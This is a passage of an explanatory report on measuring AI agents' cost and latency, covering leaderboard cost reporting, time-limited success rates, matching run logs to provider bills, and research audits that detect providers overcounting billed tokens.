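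The difference can be even larger. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website lists two systems with the same accuracy, 9.2%, at costs of $111.11 and $1.74. The website's developers have paused adding new models, so its prices are becoming less useful. The price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen by 80% between the model's release and the paper. After a fall of that size, model calls that had cost $100 would cost $20.

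The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, calculates costs from public retail prices, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*. It reports a single run, not an average, and caps spending at $10,000 per run. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task but omits systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, however well they score.

Arena, which ranks models using people's real sessions with them, reports the price per task on its Agent Arena leaderboard. It counts at most the first three tasks in each session, because later tasks cost more as the conversation grows. Without this limit, models that people use for longer would seem expensive. The limit makes models easier to compare, but it can understate what a user with long sessions pays. Arena also reports the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost, which show how expensive long tasks get.

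On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed a cost per task of $1.78 for Claude Opus 5 at its high setting and $1.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its extra-high setting. These figures can't be converted into costs per verified success, because Arena's performance score, net improvement, combines signals such as task completion and tool reliability and doesn't measure the share of tasks that a trusted check confirmed as successful.

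### Success within a time limit

For latency, Dong and colleagues propose reporting the success rate at several time limits. The table gives hypothetical results for two agents, as shares of all attempts.

| Time limit | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 35% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 48% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 65% |

Agent A is better for a user who needs an answer within five minutes, and Agent B is better for one who can wait half an hour, a difference that a single average time wouldn't show. Failed and timed-out attempts stay in the calculation, so a developer can't improve the result by leaving out slow failures. The measured time should run from the user's request to the final answer, including routing, checks and retries.

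Test conditions also affect measured latency. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran evaluations on hundreds of virtual machines at once and warns that its timings may not represent normal use, because so many simultaneous requests can exceed providers' rate limits. A latency report should therefore state the number of simultaneous runs, the hardware and the computing limits.

Some tasks give the agent only a brief opportunity to act. A link may expire, or a computer may accept a key press only while it is starting up. For these tasks, Dong and colleagues propose a measure called critical-window slack:

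slack = (R − r + 1) / R.

R is the number of chances to act before the window closes, and r is the chance on which the agent takes the correct action. Suppose a link stays active for five chances. An agent that clicks it on the second chance scores (5 − 2 + 1) / 5 = 0.8, one that waits until the fifth scores 0.2, and one that misses it scores 0.

Slack counts chances instead of seconds, so it doesn't depend on hardware speed. But if the benchmark waits for each action, an agent that takes a minute per step can score the same as one that takes a second. Dong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to also report how often agents miss real-time deadlines. Their audit concerns wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how well these latency measures work in practice.

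### Matching the logs to the bill

Cost figures usually come from run logs, which can be incomplete. The developers of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that providers count tokens differently and change their prices often. They also found critical bugs in the logging software they used. A developer can look for such errors by comparing the logs with the provider's bill:

1. Use a separate account or access key for the evaluation, so that charges for other work don't get mixed in.
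2. Record every request, including retries and failures, with its time, model and token counts by type.
3. Multiply the counts by the prices that applied on that date.
4. Compare the result with the bill for each model and type of token.
5. Trace any difference to particular requests, prices, discounts or credits.

Comparing only the totals can hide errors that offset each other. In the $60 example, suppose $5 goes to tools and computers and the other $55 is billed by a single model provider. The logs omit $7 of retries but overstate the cost of cached input by $4, so they total $52. The $3 difference looks minor, but the errors add up to $11. Comparing costs by token type would reveal the caching error, and matching individual requests would reveal the missing retries.

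Retries are easy to miss if the software repeats a failed request automatically and logs only the last try. A request can also time out on the developer's side while the provider finishes processing and charges for it. If the total calculated from the logs is higher than the bill, likely causes are discounts, credits, or cached input that the calculation counted at full price.

The logs and the bill can match closely, as Weinberger and Hozez found when they checked Claude Code's charges. But both rely on the provider's token counts, so even an exact match can't show that those counts are right.

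### Can users trust the provider's token count?

Many reasoning models produce text that the user pays for but never sees. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden reasoning often contains more than ten times as many tokens as the answer. A user who has only the answer can't check most of the tokens the provider charged for.

Even visible text doesn't have a single correct token count, because a model's vocabulary can include both a whole word and its fragments, and the model can generate either. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might generate as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", "," and " Morocco". A dishonest provider could claim that the model had split " Morocco" into " Mor", "oc" and "co". The paper gives the new total as seven tokens, but the split it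 prints has six. At a fixed price per token, a customer billed for six would pay 50% more for the same text.

One unusual split doesn't prove dishonesty, because models sometimes generate them. Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore test whether a provider's counts are too high on average. For each response, an independent auditor has the model reproduce the same text, blocking any token that would change it. The auditor uses several such samples to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need. The evidence from response i is

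E_i = reported tokens − estimated tokens.

The auditor combines the evidence in a running score M, which starts at 1:

M_i = M_(i−1) × (1 + λ × E_i).

The weight λ determines how strongly each response affects the score M, and it has to be small enough that a single low count can't make M negative. To limit the chance of ever accusing an honest provider to 5%, the auditor flags the provider only if M exceeds 1 / 0.05 = 20. Suppose λ is 0.05 and every report is 2 tokens too high. Each response then multiplies M by 1.1, and M passes 20 after 32 responses. For an honest provider, the differences average zero, so M doesn't tend to grow.

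In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test detected simulated overreporting within about 70 responses. But the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, whereas the provider of a closed model would have to grant access.

*CoIn* addresses reasoning that even the auditor can't read. It requires the provider to do three things:

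1. Convert each reasoning token, and each block of tokens, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model the auditor chose.
2. Compute a short code, called a hash, from the numbers for each token, and combine the hashes in a tree. The provider gives the auditor the final hash, which commits it to the whole set.
3. Reveal the numbers for randomly chosen tokens on request, with the other hashes needed to recompute the final one.

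If the provider changes a token's numbers afterwards, the final hash no longer matches. But the hashes can't show whether the tokens were useful, so a dishonest provider could add filler before computing the hashes. *CoIn* also uses trained classifiers to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

Sun and colleagues added extra tokens to reasoning data from DeepSeek-R1 and then tested the method on it. The method detected up to 94.7% of the inflated counts, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were forged. A provider that added a small amount of filler would therefore often escape detection. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Token Inflation* (May 2026) that a dishonest provider could defeat *CoIn*, the sequential test and a third audit called PALACE.

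These papers show that overcharging is possible and can be hard to detect. Artola Velasco and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to overreport tokens. The researchers themselves created the false counts in their experiments, so none of this is evidence that any named provider has overcharged.

The billed amount is part of an agent's cost to the buyer, even if the token count behind it is inaccurate. If the count were inflated, the cost per verified success would still reflect what the buyer paid, but a comparison of how many tokens two models need would be wrong.
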